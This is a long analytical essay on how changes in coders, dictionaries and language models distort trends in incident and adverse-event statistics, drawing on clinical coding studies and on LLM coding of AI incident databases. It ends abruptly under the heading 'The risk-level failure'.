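In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, a team of two experts reviewed the records of 25 patients in 2007 and found 34 adverse drug events. When the same team reviewed the records again a year later, it missed two of these events and found two new ones. The total was again 34, so an annual count would not have shown that some codes had changed. Kappa between the two reviews was 0.74 for whether a patient had an event. All four changes involved events that the team had found only by reading the whole chart. Both times, the team found all ten events linked to triggers, which are predefined warning signs in a record.

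In 2007, four coders in a much larger Dutch study recoded 10,833 death certificates from May 2005. *The reliability of cause-of-death coding in The Netherlands* reports that coders were consistent with themselves 89% of the time on average, while agreement among the four was 78%. Reliability was above 90% for major causes such as cancers and heart attacks, and below 70% for chronic diseases such as diabetes and kidney failure. In 2.2% of cases, the coders agreed that the 2005 code should be different. These cases are the most likely to reflect a shared change in coding habits, though they could equally be ordinary mistakes from 2005.

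The best evidence on incident-like judgements comes from a hospital committee in Maastricht that reviews patients' deaths. Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, gave the committee 50 records that it had already judged, and hid the earlier results. The committee found adverse events in 25 records the first time and 28 the second, with 22 in common, for a kappa of 0.64.

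The committee's judgements of whether an event was preventable were less stable. Of the 23 events judged in both rounds, it changed its judgement on eight, seven of them from "potentially preventable" to "not preventable". McNemar's test, the usual check for such an imbalance, uses only the codes that changed. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of drift.

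Even the hint may have another explanation. One specialist studies each record and presents it to the rest of the committee, and in some cases a different specialist did so the second time. The published figures imply these results:

| Who presented the record the second time | Events judged twice | Preventability judgement changed |
|---|---|---|
| The same specialist | 12 | 2 |
| A different specialist | 11 | 6 |

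(The paper gives agreement for the same specialist as 57%, but that can't be right, because kappa was 0.64 and kappa is never higher than raw agreement. The other figures all fit 10 of 12, or 83%.)

So who presented the case could explain much of what looks like a committee changing its standards, though the numbers are too small to be sure. Klein and colleagues suspect the underlying problem is that "preventable" has no clear definition, which would leave each presenter free to supply one.

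Another way to look for drift is to compare human coders with a program that can't drift. In rural South Africa, physicians and a program called InterVA both assigned causes of death from verbal autopsies, which are interviews with relatives of the dead. *Verbal autopsy-based cause-specific mortality trends in rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, 2000-2009* compares the two for each year from 2000 to 2008, using broad groups of causes. Agreement fell from 82% in 2001 to 75% in 2005, then rose to 79% by 2008. The study reports no significant change over time. The confidence intervals for 2001 and 2005 don't overlap, so agreement probably did vary, but the drop didn't last. The physicians may not have caused it, because agreement also differed by age. It was only 61% for children under five and 86% for people aged 15 to 49, so a change in the ages of the dead would also move the average.

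Direct evidence on coder drift is thin. These studies compare two occasions or use a program as the standard for comparison, and none follows people who code incident narratives from month to month. They show that repeat coding is noisy, especially for judgements like preventability, but not how quickly or in which direction a coder's habits tend to shift.

### A new team

Codes can change more when different people assign them than when the same people assign them again later. In the study of older patients, kappa was 0.74 when the same team repeated its review after a year and 0.24 between different reviewers.

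Even officially trained coders can code the same record differently. *Reliability of coding causes of death with ICD-10 in Germany* (2010) compared two official coding offices on 372 death certificates. Both used the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the World Health Organization's standard list. The offices gave the same three-character code to 209 certificates (56%) and agreed on the broad chapter for 78.2%. If one office had taken over the other's work, up to 44% of the three-character codes could have changed at the handover.

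Research teams also change coders partway through a project. In the Australian study of incident investigations, Bowditch and colleagues used five researchers in groups that worked at different times, with no more than two people working at once. If a team like this codes its reports in date order, different pairs will code the early and late reports, and nobody can tell whether a change in the codes comes from the coders or the events. Coding the reports in random order avoids this without extra work. Any drift or handover then affects all years about equally, which makes the data noisier but doesn't create a trend.

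### A new dictionary

A new version of MedDRA comes out every six months (Danish Medicines Agency, *Guidance on MedDRA version upgrade*, 2007). Version 29.0, released in March 2026, has 1,042 approved changes, according to the newsletter RegIntelHub.

Tonéatti and colleagues tested how an update affects existing data by applying version 6.1 to HIV trial events they had coded with version 5.0. They called the impact limited, and for their data it probably was. But the impact depends on how the changes are spread across categories. If an update moves 40 events out of 40 different categories, each loses only one. If all 40 come from a single category of 60, that category loses two thirds of its events.

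Death statistics show how uneven the changes can be. In January 2020, the United Kingdom's Office for National Statistics (ONS) moved to new coding software that also applied newer ICD rules. Before the move, it coded 42,413 deaths from 2017 with both the old and the new software. More than 98% stayed in the same ICD chapter.

| Underlying cause of death | Old software | New software | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
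| Infections | 430 | 345 | −19.8% |
| Nervous system | 2,625 | 2,776 | +5.8% |
| Digestive system | 2,007 | 2,072 | +3.2% |
| Circulatory system | 10,718 | 10,632 | −0.8% |
| Cancers and other tumours | 11,625 | 11,681 | +0.5% |

Deaths coded as infections fell by a fifth, largely because a new rule attributes more sepsis deaths to an earlier serious illness. The circulatory disease category lost one more death than infections did, although it was 25 times as large. Small rule changes also distort an AI incident database most in its rare categories, which are the ones people most want to watch.

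A total can stay nearly the same while the codes within it change. The chapter that includes diabetes went from 667 deaths to 666, but 25 of the 68 deaths coded as unspecified diabetes without complications moved to a code for diabetes with other complications.

ONS publishes comparability ratios to connect the old series to the new one. For infections the ratio is 345 / 430 = 0.80, so 1,000 infection deaths under the old software correspond to about 800 under the new. The text of the release defines the ratio as old divided by new, but its table uses new divided by old, so an analyst who followed the text would adjust in the wrong direction. ONS repeated the comparison for the next update, in January 2022, and also compared the newest software directly with the version from before 2020.

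Double coding like this measures the size of a break but not whether the old or new codes are closer to the truth. When the Netherlands replaced manual coding with software in 2013, deaths attributed to unspecified dementia rose by 18% in a year. Harteloh and Boukema (2019), in *De rol van dementie als doodsoorzaak*, asked doctors who had mentioned dementia on a death certificate what part it had played, and 448 replied. The software had selected dementia as the underlying cause in 67% of cases. The doctors did so in 58%, counting those who called it the "direct" cause, as Harteloh and Boukema think one should. Weighted to the national statistics, the software's overstatement of dementia deaths was almost 23%.

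The software was perfectly consistent. In the statistical model, only where the doctor had written "dementia" on the form predicted the software's choice. But 29% of doctors had put it in a place that didn't match what they meant. The human coders' lower figure may have been closer to the doctors' view, although the survey covered certificates from 2017 and didn't test manual coding.

Sometimes a count depends so completely on a rule that no version of the count is neutral. *COVID-19 as cause of death* examines all 51,288 Dutch death certificates from 2020 to 2022 that mention COVID-19. Different rules for selecting the underlying cause give different numbers of COVID-19 deaths from the same certificates.

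Counts can also change even if no report is recoded. MedDRA version 29.0 included 255 term changes that affect Standardised MedDRA Queries, according to RegIntelHub, so the same query can return a different number of reports after an upgrade.

### Reporters who write differently

A change in how people report is harder to detect, because recoding the old texts doesn't reveal it. Even a few questions can cause such a change. After answering Harteloh and Boukema's questions about dementia, 7.8% of the doctors said they would now fill in the same death certificate differently, most often by moving dementia from the main causal chain to the contributing causes. A national training course on death certificates could therefore make dementia deaths appear to fall.

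AI incident data will have a much bigger shift of this kind when company reports under the EU AI Act, which give version numbers and root causes, are added to the press accounts. If a database puts both in one series, technical causes will seem to surge that year. Keeping them in separate series would prevent this, and comparing the accounts of events that appear in both would show how much the two kinds of writer differ.

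### Keeping human coders steady

Retraining is the obvious remedy for drift. Coders work through narratives with known answers, discuss their mistakes, and return to the written rules. But successful retraining also changes the coding. If the invented hospital had retrained its coder between the two years and raised her sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.90, the training itself would have increased the published share. A team should record the date of each training session and have coders code the same sample before and after it.

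To detect drift, coders must recode old cases blind. Each month, someone mixes a few narratives from earlier years into the coders' normal work, without the dates or the first codes. If coders know which narratives are tests, they may take more care over them. Klein and colleagues chose records that were several years old and locked the earlier results away, and still couldn't rule out that committee members remembered some cases. Famous AI incidents will be hard to disguise, so obscure ones are better. The team should then count how many cases switched in each direction between codes, since the category totals can change while overall agreement stays the same.

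For a planned change, such as a new codebook or a handover between coders, double coding gives the most useful information. Both coders, or the same coder with both codebooks, code the same sample, and the team publishes the resulting table. ONS sampled one week from each quarter so that seasonal causes of death wouldn't distort the comparison, but its sample was still too small to measure the effect on rare causes. The Dutch statistics office, CBS, avoided that problem by having every manually coded form from 2009 retyped and run through the new software, as its *Verschuivingen in de doodsoorzakenstatistiek bij de introductie van het automatisch coderen* (2014) describes. AI incident databases are small enough to double code in full.

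A log of decisions helps coders code similar difficult cases the same way. MedDRA's maintainers keep a public log where users can look up every change request considered since version 5.1, according to MedDRA MSSO's *What's New MedDRA Version 25.1* (2022). A log is most valuable when coders also use it to revisit old data. When Bowditch and colleagues added a category for recommendations about "sharing learning", they recoded the relevant recommendations they had already classified. Otherwise, recommendations of this kind would have seemed to first appear halfway through the project.

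Readers can judge these precautions only if studies report them. Griffey, Adler and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to state how they audited reviewers and gave them feedback, as part of a 44-item checklist in *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*. If researchers follow the checklist, there may eventually be enough data to tell how common drift is.

### Language models vary between runs

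A fixed language model can give the same narrative two different codes, even on the same day. This isn't drift in the strict sense, because the model doesn't tire or pick up habits from colleagues as human coders can.

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software then chooses one. When a setting called temperature is zero, the software takes the most probable option. At higher settings it chooses partly at random. Even at zero the output can vary, because servers process many requests together, and the grouping can affect how the arithmetic is rounded. A rounding difference changes the choice only when two options are almost tied. When a model writes out its reasoning before giving a code, many such near-ties occur, and one different word early on can lead to a different code.

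Suppose a database holds 100 narratives like the triage story, and a model gives each one a 60% probability of being "system failure" and a 40% probability of being "overreliance".

| How the software chooses | Expected "system failure" codes | Narratives coded the same way in two runs |
|---|---|---|
| At random, in proportion to the probabilities | 60 | 52 |
| Most common code from five random runs | 68 | 57 |
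| Always the most probable code | 100 | 100, apart from rounding effects |

Random choice is unreliable for individual narratives, but the errors mostly cancel in the count of system failures, which would usually fall between 50 and 70. Always taking the most probable code is far more reliable, but it leaves no narratives coded as overreliance. A team that lowers the temperature halfway through a project to make its coding more consistent can therefore raise the count of system failures by two thirds, with the same model, prompt and narratives. In a real archive the probabilities would differ between narratives and the jump would be smaller. The temperature still has to stay fixed, and more consistent output does not mean the codes are more accurate.

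### A changed model is a new coder

Drift is gradual, but switching to a new model version is like replacing all the human coders at once. A research team may not know thevesion has changed, because a provider can direct a general model name to a newer one. Providers also retire old models, so a team can't count on using the same model for ten years unless it runs one on its own machines. Editing the prompt has a similar effect to changing the model, since the prompt usually contains the codebook. A new limit on input length can also change the codes if it cuts off the last paragraphs of long articles.

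Changes in coding matter most where no person reviews the codes. If the OECD's monitor switched to a model that was slightly more likely to classify a news story as describing actual harm, its hazard count would fall and its incident count would rise from one day to the next.

The Dutch dementia figures show how far a category can move when the automated coder changes, but that software follows fixed rules, so the figures don't show how much a language model will vary. A team has to measure this with its own narratives and categories. The first step is to measure the background noise by running the same narratives several times with nothing changed, a self-consistency check that MIT's pilot of AI-coded incidents also included. The team then changes one thing at a time, such as the model, the prompt or a setting. If two runs with the same setup disagree on 5% of narratives and the old and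 new models disagree on 6%, the new model may have added very little disagreement. The team should still check whether the disagreements lean one way, because random variation would move codes in both directions about equally.

The team can make this check routine with a frozen reference set, a fixed collection of narratives with reference labels, which are codes that careful human reviewers have settled. The team runs the set before every planned change, and also on a schedule in case the provider has changed something without announcing it.

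The set needs enough serious reports and enough others. If 10% of 200 randomly chosen reports are serious, the set has only 20 serious ones. A coder whose sensitivity rose from 0.70 to 0.90, as at the invented hospital, would miss 2 of them instead of 6, a difference that could easily be chance. With 100 serious reports and 400 others, missed cases would fall from 30 to 10 and false alarms would rise from 20 to 40, and both changes would be hard to overlook.

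A frozen set also becomes less useful over time. It can't contain kinds of failure that nobody had seen when the team assembled it, so the team should add a new batch each year and report results for the old and new batches separately. If the narratives and labels are public, a later model may have been trained on them, and its score would be weak evidence of how well it codes new narratives. When the codebook changes, people also have to review the reference labels, or a model will score lower for following the new rules.

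### Recoding the archive

A language model can recode every narrative in a database in a few hours, which few human teams have the resources to do. Recoding everything is the cleanest way to deal with a changed coder, because the same model, prompt and settings then apply to every year. In the invented hospital, recoding both years with the second year's coding habits gives 18% in both years, so the false rise disappears.

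The measured share is still wrong, though, because the true share is 10%. Real changes also still look smaller than they are after recoding. If the true share of serious reports doubled from 10% to 20%, this coder's results would show a rise from 18% to 26%, which is an increase of 44% instead of 100%.

A model trained in 2026 may also have learned from later articles how a 2023 investigation ended, and this may affect how it codes the original story. The new code could well be more accurate, but hindsight would improve the codes for early years more than those for recent ones, because older incidents have had more time for investigations to finish. That difference would create a trend in the data that comes from the coding, not the incidents. The prompt can include instructions to use only the text provided and to quote the sentence that supports each code, so that a person can check it.

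Recoding is possible only if someone has kept the narratives. Otherwise, statisticians can estimate the size of a break from the totals alone. *A Novel Time Series Approach to Bridge Coding Changes* (van der Stegen, Koren and colleagues, 2014) does this for countries that moved from the ninth edition of the ICD to the tenth. Its model estimates jumps in each cause's share of deaths at the time of the change, and keeps the corrections consistent across causes. A method like this needs a long, fairly smooth series, but AI incident data are short and volatile. A real surge in the month of a model upgrade would also look just like a coding effect.

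Using a comparability ratio takes less work than full recoding, but the ratio changes with the mix of events, so one year's ratio can be wrong for another year. At the invented hospital, the ratio between the two years' coding is 18 / 11.5 = 1.57. If 20% of reports had truly been serious, the same two sets of coding habits would have given 26% and 18%, a ratio of 1.44.

Recoding also changes figures that people have already used. After the hospital recodes its archive, the first year's 11.5% becomes 18%, and anyone who compares an old annual report with the new one will find the same false rise that recoding was supposed to remove. The database therefore has to keep the old codes and give every release a version number, so that readers can reproduce old figures. It should also publish a table showing how many narratives moved from each category to every other. Some safety databases let staff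 preview such changes. Oracle's *Recode a MedDRA or MedDRA J dictionary* describes a view-only mode that logs which cases and fields a new MedDRA version would affect. An AI incident database could preview a new model's codes in the same way, and have people read the narratives that would change category before it replaces any published figure.

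## Language models as coders of clinical reports

Recoding an archive with a language model is worthwhile only if the new codes are accurate. Most of the evidence on their accuracy comes from medicine, and nearly all of that comes from research projects rather than systems that regulators routinely use.

### A coding pipeline, step by step

Researchers usually split the work into steps, because an error is easier to trace when each step has its own output. Here is an invented post about a weight-loss injection:

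> Two days after my second shot I was nauseous all morning and my stomach really hurt. My sister got pancreatitis on the same drug.

| Step | Correct result | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Find the events | The writer's nausea and stomach pain | Missing the stomach pain, or recording the sister's pancreatitis as the writer's |
| Retrieve candidate terms | A short list that includes "nausea" and "stomach pain" | A list with no suitable term |
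| Choose a term | "Nausea" and "stomach pain" | Turning a symptom into a diagnosis ("pancreatitis"), or using the wrong level of detail ("gastrointestinal disorder") |
| Check the term | Both terms exist in the current MedDRA version | An invented term ("post-injection stomach pain") or an outdated one |
| Send doubtful cases to a person | No referral needed | A wrong code that nobody has reason to doubt |

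*AskGLP1* (Xue, Somani and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors at most of these steps. Its system codes posts on Reddit and the health website WebMD about drugs such as Ozempic. A classifier first picks out posts that describe real use of a drug in some detail. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then extracts the side effects in the writer's own words and cites the sentences they came from. A program checks that the words occur in those sentences.

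Missed events, which no later step can recover, were the biggest problem. The classifier kept only 41 of the 59 posts that human reviewers would have kept (69%). In the Reddit posts that passed, the model found 78% of the side effects, and 88% of those it extracted were correct. If the posts that the classifier wrongly dropped had as many side effects per post, the two steps together found about 54% of them (0.69 × 0.78).

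People also find this step hard. Before the two human annotators resolved their disagreements, their lists of the side effects reported on Reddit matched each other with an F1 score of 0.65. The model's list matched the final labels with an F1 score of about 0.83.

The retrieval step is needed because people rarely use a dictionary's exact wording. In *CTG-DB* (2026), which standardises data from the US trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov, only 18.4% of distinct adverse-event descriptions matched a MedDRA term exactly. Approximate matching raised this to 59.2%. Xue and colleagues instead use software that turns phrases into lists of numbers, which are similar for phrases with similar meanings. It compares each description with 82,124 lowest-level terms and retrieves the 10 closest.

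GPT-6 Luna then picks one of the 10 candidate terms, or none. Its prompt includes MedDRA's rule against adding information, with the reminder that "a symptom is not a diagnosis". For side effects, its choice led to the same preferred term as the human reference in 96 of 100 cases. But the people who made the reference chose from the same 10, so this figure leaves out cases where the right term was missing from the list. For the reasons people gave for taking a drug, accuracy was 89%, but it fell to 81% once the researchers counted the 13 reasons for which no candidate was suitable.

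A better search for candidate codes can improve the final codes without changing the model. *Large language models as medical code selectors* tested how well 33 models chose among candidate primary-care codes for 437 clinical expressions in Brazilian Portuguese. Twenty-eight models had an F1 score above 0.8, and improving the search engine raised scores by up to 4 points.

Invented terms are the easiest of these errors to prevent. Restricting the model to a list of real terms prevents them, and ordinary software can check any term against the current dictionary. Xue and colleagues had to update terms in older reports to the FDA, which used MedDRA versions 16.0 to 29.0, and only 4 of 1,061,384 entries had no match in version 29.1. Restricting the list and checking the dictionary don't prevent the model from choosing a real term that is wrong for the report.

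### Which cases go to a person?

A model can refer doubtful cases only if something distinguishes them from the rest. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise such cases themselves. It gave 15 models 5,074 generated accounts of hospital events and asked whether each was reportable under Minnesota's rules, which list 29 types of event. For 257 accounts, the correct answer was "uncertain" because the rules did not cover the event or were contradictory. Two patient-safety experts checked a sample of 90 accounts and agreed with the intended answer for 87.

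| Model | Correct verdicts | F1 score (out of 100) for recognising uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.3% | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 79.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.3% | 57.1 |
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 12.8 |

GPT-5 was only about four points behind GPT-5.5 on verdicts but was far worse at recognising uncertainty. Uncertain cases made up 5% of the test, so a model that never answered "uncertain" could still have scored 95%. A team that plans to let a model decide which cases to refer should test separately how well it recognises uncertainty. Real reports are probably harder, because Han and colleagues generated each account from a specification and discarded any that failed an automatic check.

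Another option is to run the model several times and have a person review the reports on which its answers differ. Krifors, Beskow and colleagues (2026), in *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model*, obtained six answers for each Swedish incident report, three from a prompt to classify the report and three from a prompt to review that classification. They suggest trusting splits of 6–0 and 5–1 and sending 4–2 and 3–3 to a person. This rule can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time, and they don't report how many wrong codes it would have caught.

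### Tasks where models do well

Models are most accurate when the text states the answer and the categories are clear. In *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset*, Kefala, Painter and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek V3 to extract side effects from the official product information for 1,513 medicines. Two researchers compared the results with the latest document for each product. Extraction was 95.1% accurate, and the most common error was missing a side effect.

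These misses matter because the dataset is meant to record when regulators first listed each side effect. If the model overlooks an effect in one version of a document and finds it in the next, the recorded date could be too late. The researchers checked only the latest versions by hand, although the dataset draws on 17,763 versions.

Of the extracted side effects, 73.5% exactly matched a MedDRA term, about four times the share in the trial registry, probably because regulators already use MedDRA's wording in these documents. For the others, the model named one to three likely system organ classes and then picked a preferred term from within them, which gave a term to another 22.2% of the total. Together, these steps gave a term to 95.7% of the side effects, but this figure doesn't measure how many of the terms were correct. Kefala and colleagues warn that some are only near matches.

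Their pipeline also has an error unrelated to the language model. When a preferred term belongs to several system organ classes, the program keeps the last one in the file instead of the primary one. Influenza could therefore count as a respiratory disorder instead of an infection. The program would make the same error every time, so repeated runs would agree perfectly. Xue and colleagues found a similar fault in a standardised field of the FDA's public data, which labelled 99.8% of Ozempic entries as Rybelsus, another brand of the same drug.

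#### An older result on vaccine reports

*Task as Context Prompting for Accurate Medical Symptom Coding* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 487 US reports of symptoms after vaccination. GPT-4 Turbo had a precision of 0.999 (almost every term it assigned was correct) and a sensitivity of 0.998. These models are now outdated, but people could easily misread the result as evidence that MedDRA coding was already solved.

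The prompt included the MedDRA terms already attached to each report, so the model only had to find the words that matched each term. It didn't have to search a dictionary of 80,000 terms or find events that the original coder had missed. Even with this help, GPT-4 Turbo's precision was 0.887 when the prompt asked it to extract all the symptoms first and match them afterwards. Several models also did worse on rare symptoms, although only 22 reports contained one of the 50 rarest.

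#### Types of patient-safety incident

Krifors and colleagues used o4-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, to classify whether incident reports described a medication error. It agreed with two pharmacists on 192 of 200 reports (96.0%). Agreement fell to 76.5% when it classified the type of error, such as prescribing, dispensing or administration. Human coders also agree less on finer categories.

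The 96% is hard to interpret because the article doesn't say how many of the 200 reports described medication errors. Such errors make up 5–6% of all incidents in the region. If the sample had the same proportion, answering "no" every time would have been right for about 94% of reports.

How Krifors and colleagues developed their prompt may be more useful to other teams than their final score. They first gave the model examples from the hospital's existing records, which more than 500 people had classified inconsistently, and agreement was only about 50%. A model that learns from an archive's old codes can also learn their inconsistencies. Agreement rose to about 75% with explicit rules, and the final prompt also included pharmacists' working habits that nobody had written down before.

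#### Rare events

A sensitive and specific model can still be wrong about most of the cases it flags. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy*, a review, describes a comparison in which sensitivity was about 95% and specificity about 94%, but precision was only about 15%.

These figures are consistent if about 1.1% of patient encounters involved an adverse event. In 10,000 encounters, the model would then flag about 105 of the 110 with an adverse event and about 593 of the 9,890 without one. Counting the flags would make adverse events look more than six times as common as they were. As a first filter, though, the model would cut the records people have to read from 10,000 to about 700, while missing about 5 adverse events.

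### Tasks where clinicians disagree

On other tasks, such as rating severity, the reference labels are uncertain because clinicians given the same report reach different answers. *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports* (2025) tested models that pick out high-severity incidents in radiation treatment for cancer. It cites a study of 28 staff in one department whose agreement on severity, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.376.

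The test measured how often a model ranked a randomly chosen severe report above a randomly chosen milder one. Guessing would give 0.5. The models' results were 0.85 and 0.74, compared with 0.81 for people. But two hospitals could give the same text different severity scores, so a model trained on one hospital's scores could look inaccurate at another without misreading anything.

#### Did the drug cause it?

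Judging whether a drug caused an event is harder than naming the event. Many assessors use the Naranjo scale, which has ten questions on topics such as timing, other possible causes and objective evidence. They use the total score to rate causation as doubtful, possible, probable or definite. The WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre have a similar set of categories, which assessors assign without adding up a score.

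Three studies from 2026 compared models with experts on reports to the FDA:

- Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, used the Naranjo scale.
- Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026), in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, also used it, but split the work among several model-based agents, each with its own task.
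- Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, used the WHO categories and compared four models.

The fourth row of the table below gives a simple benchmark, the agreement reached by always choosing the experts' most common category.

| | Heckmann and colleagues | Lopez and colleagues | Ha and colleagues |
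|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2; a person assigned the scores | Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the four |
| Sample | 100 reports | 1,562 drug-event pairs from 215 reports | 337 drug-event pairs from 55 reports |
| Same category as the experts | 45% | 79% | 80% |
| Always the commonest category | 65% | 56% | 61% |

GPT-5.2 did worse than someone who answered "possible" every time. Heckmann and colleagues then raised its agreement to 72% by adjusting the temperature separately for each report, using a score that compared the model's answers with the experts'. This can't be done for a new report, which has no expert answers yet, so 72% is not an estimate of how the model would perform in practice.

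Much of the disagreement came from one question, whether the event followed the drug. In the full set of 723 reports, the experts gave no points for timing in 99% of cases because the treatment dates were missing. GPT-5.2 often inferred the timing from context and gave two points. Human coders also disagree about whether to code strictly or infer. A clear instruction in the prompt might fix much of the disagreement between GPT-5.2 and the experts.

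An instruction is less likely to improve agreement on the question about other possible causes. GPT-5.2's kappa with the experts was 0.18 on this question. In the study by Lopez and colleagues, kappa was 0.27, although raw agreement was 85%. Experts also often disagree with each other on it. Heckmann and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Arimone and colleagues in which five senior specialists judged 31 drug-event pairs. The specialists' kappa was 0.12 on the search for causes other than the drug and 0.05 overall.

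The experts in Ha and colleagues' study agreed far better, with a kappa of 0.76. They had missed their agreement target in a first practice round, then discussed how to interpret the criteria and practised again. Ha and colleagues also included only reports with full start and end dates for every drug, which many reports lack. So the disagreement in 2007 could have been avoided, but that takes training and more complete reports than most assessors receive.

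On those favourable reports, the best model's kappa with the experts was 0.64. It did well on "unlikely" (F1 0.90) but poorly on "possible" (F1 0.29), the category for cases where the drug and something else are both plausible explanations. Agreement between the same model's codes across five runs reached a kappa of up to 0.92. Many of its errors were therefore repeated from run to run, and a rule that refers reports for review only when the runs disagree would have missed them.

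The 79% in the study by Lopez and colleagues needs more caution. One report supplied 371 of the 1,562 pairs, so the result depends heavily on a single patient. Also, a junior assessor, rather than the agents, assigned the final scores after reading the agents' evidence. A junior assessor had also drafted the experts' reference scores. If the same person did both, as the description suggests, part of the agreement is between two sets of scores from one person.

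Models have improved on some of these questions. According to Heckmann and colleagues, a 2025 study by Abate and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the WHO's method for vaccine reports only 34% of the time. That model is long out of date, and none of the three 2026 studies tested a model as recent as GPT-6 Luna, which Xue and colleagues used. Newer models may well weigh evidence better, but they can't supply treatment dates that nobody recorded.

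### When reviewers see the model's suggestion

Many of these researchers recommend that a model suggest a code and a person make the final decision. Agreement between reviewers is then weaker evidence that the codes are correct, because two reviewers who simply accept the same model's suggestions will agree on every record and repeat all of its mistakes. Psychologists call the influence of a first suggestion anchoring.

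Lu, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework*, tested assisted review on skin reactions to cancer immunotherapy, which are hard to identify because many other conditions cause similar rashes. Two pairs of reviewers, none of them dermatologists, judged whether patients in a sample of 160 had had such a reaction. One pair read the notes unaided. The other saw a yes-or-no suggestion from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with the passages that supported it. A dermatologist who specialises in these reactions set the reference labels from the records.

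| | Unaided pair | Assisted pair |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Specificity | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| F1 score | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Kappa between the two reviewers | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Records on which they disagreed | 23.5% | 7.4% |

The assisted reviewers also said they worked faster. The article reports that their time fell by about half, but a figure caption gives averages of 15 minutes without assistance and 10 with it, a reduction of a third. Both estimates come from a survey of the reviewers, not from timing them.

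The accuracy result partly eases the worry about anchoring. Assisted reviewers who only copied the model would have matched its accuracy. In a separate test on 100 patients' notes, GPT-4o alone had a sensitivity of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.88. The assisted reviewers scored higher on both, so they probably corrected some of its mistakes.

However, the published figures can also be used to estimate how often both reviewers in a pair were wrong. The sensitivity, specificity and precision imply that about 35% of the patients had a reaction. If the accuracy figures are averages for each pair, an unaided reviewer was wrong on about 16% of records and an assisted reviewer on about 8%. On a yes-or-no question, reviewers disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. Subtracting those cases leaves about 4% of records on which both unaided reviewers were wrong and about 5% on which both assisted reviewers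 were wrong.

Assistance therefore seems to have removed mistakes that only one reviewer made, but not those that both made. Some of the shared mistakes may come from wrong suggestions and others from records that would mislead anyone, but the published totals don't show how many came from each.

A team that relies on a second coder to catch errors finds them where the two coders disagree. The assisted pair made fewer errors overall, but disagreement would have exposed only about 60% of their records with at least one error, compared with about 85% for the unaided pair. A kappa of 0.82 between assisted reviewers is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than the same kappa between reviewers who worked independently.

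The comparison is also weak because different people made up the two pairs, and the assisted pair may have been better at the task to begin with. With so few reviewers, one careful person could account for much of the difference. The reference labels also depend on a single dermatologist's judgement.

A stronger study would have every reviewer judge some records with a suggestion and others without, in random order. It would also include some deliberately wrong suggestions. If reviewers make more errors on those records than on similar records with no suggestion, the difference measures how much wrong suggestions mislead them.

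In routine work, reviewers can record their own code before they see the model's, which keeps their first judgement independent but saves less time. The model can also code blind. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, a model recoded reports of device problems submitted to the FDA without being shown the manufacturers' codes. A team can code a random sample blind and use assisted coding for everything else. The sample will then show how often the assisted reviewers repeat the model's mistakes, provided that someone determines the correct codes independently.

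## Language models as coders of AI incidents

Language models already code two large public collections of AI incidents, MIT's tracker and the OECD's monitor. Researchers also use the models to label thousands of incidents for single studies. Since 2025, several teams have compared the models' codes with people's. The samples are small, and the teams differ in how much of the model's output people saw before giving their own answers, which affects how far readers can trust each agreement figure.

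### MIT's ten-incident pilot

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original version of MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which made two calls to a Claude Sonnet model for each incident. In the first, the model summarised the news reports, listed the harms and assigned MIT's risk categories. In the second, it rated the severity of each harm using only that list, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong ratings.

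Mylius's spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from the one a person would give. A few were much further off, sometimes because the reports were sparse or inconsistent. The ratings were less accurate for harms that depend on the wording of a report than for harms that can be expressed in numbers.

A year later, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reported a more formal comparison. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on 10 incidents. The sample had one incident from each of MIT's seven risk domains, and a second from each of the three most common domains. The reviewers worked separately, followed the same instructions as the models and used no outside knowledge. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a label for every rating.

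Eight models then coded the same 10 incidents with five taxonomies. Four were Claude models (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5), two were Google models (Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview), and the others were Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2. The tracker was using Sonnet 4 at the time. MIT measured each model's agreement with the consensus and compared it with the agreement between the two reviewers before their discussion.

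| Taxonomy | Ratings | Models with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harm severity, for 10 types of harm | 100 | Several matched or beat the reviewers' agreement |
| Cause (who or what, intent, timing) | 30 | All eight beat it |
| Domain (7 options) | 10 | Most were close to it |
| Subdomain (24 options) | 10 | Some fell short, by about one incident |
| EU AI Act risk level (4 options) | 10 | Far below it |

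The reviewers agreed poorly on severity (quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.31), so a model could beat them without being very good. They agreed more on the EU AI Act's risk levels, which run from minimal to unacceptable (weighted kappa of 0.56).

The good results on cause also call for some caution. MIT measured them by exact matches, without correcting for chance. A third of the ratings concerned timing, where agreement means little because nearly every incident in the database is "post-deployment".

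#### The risk-level failure

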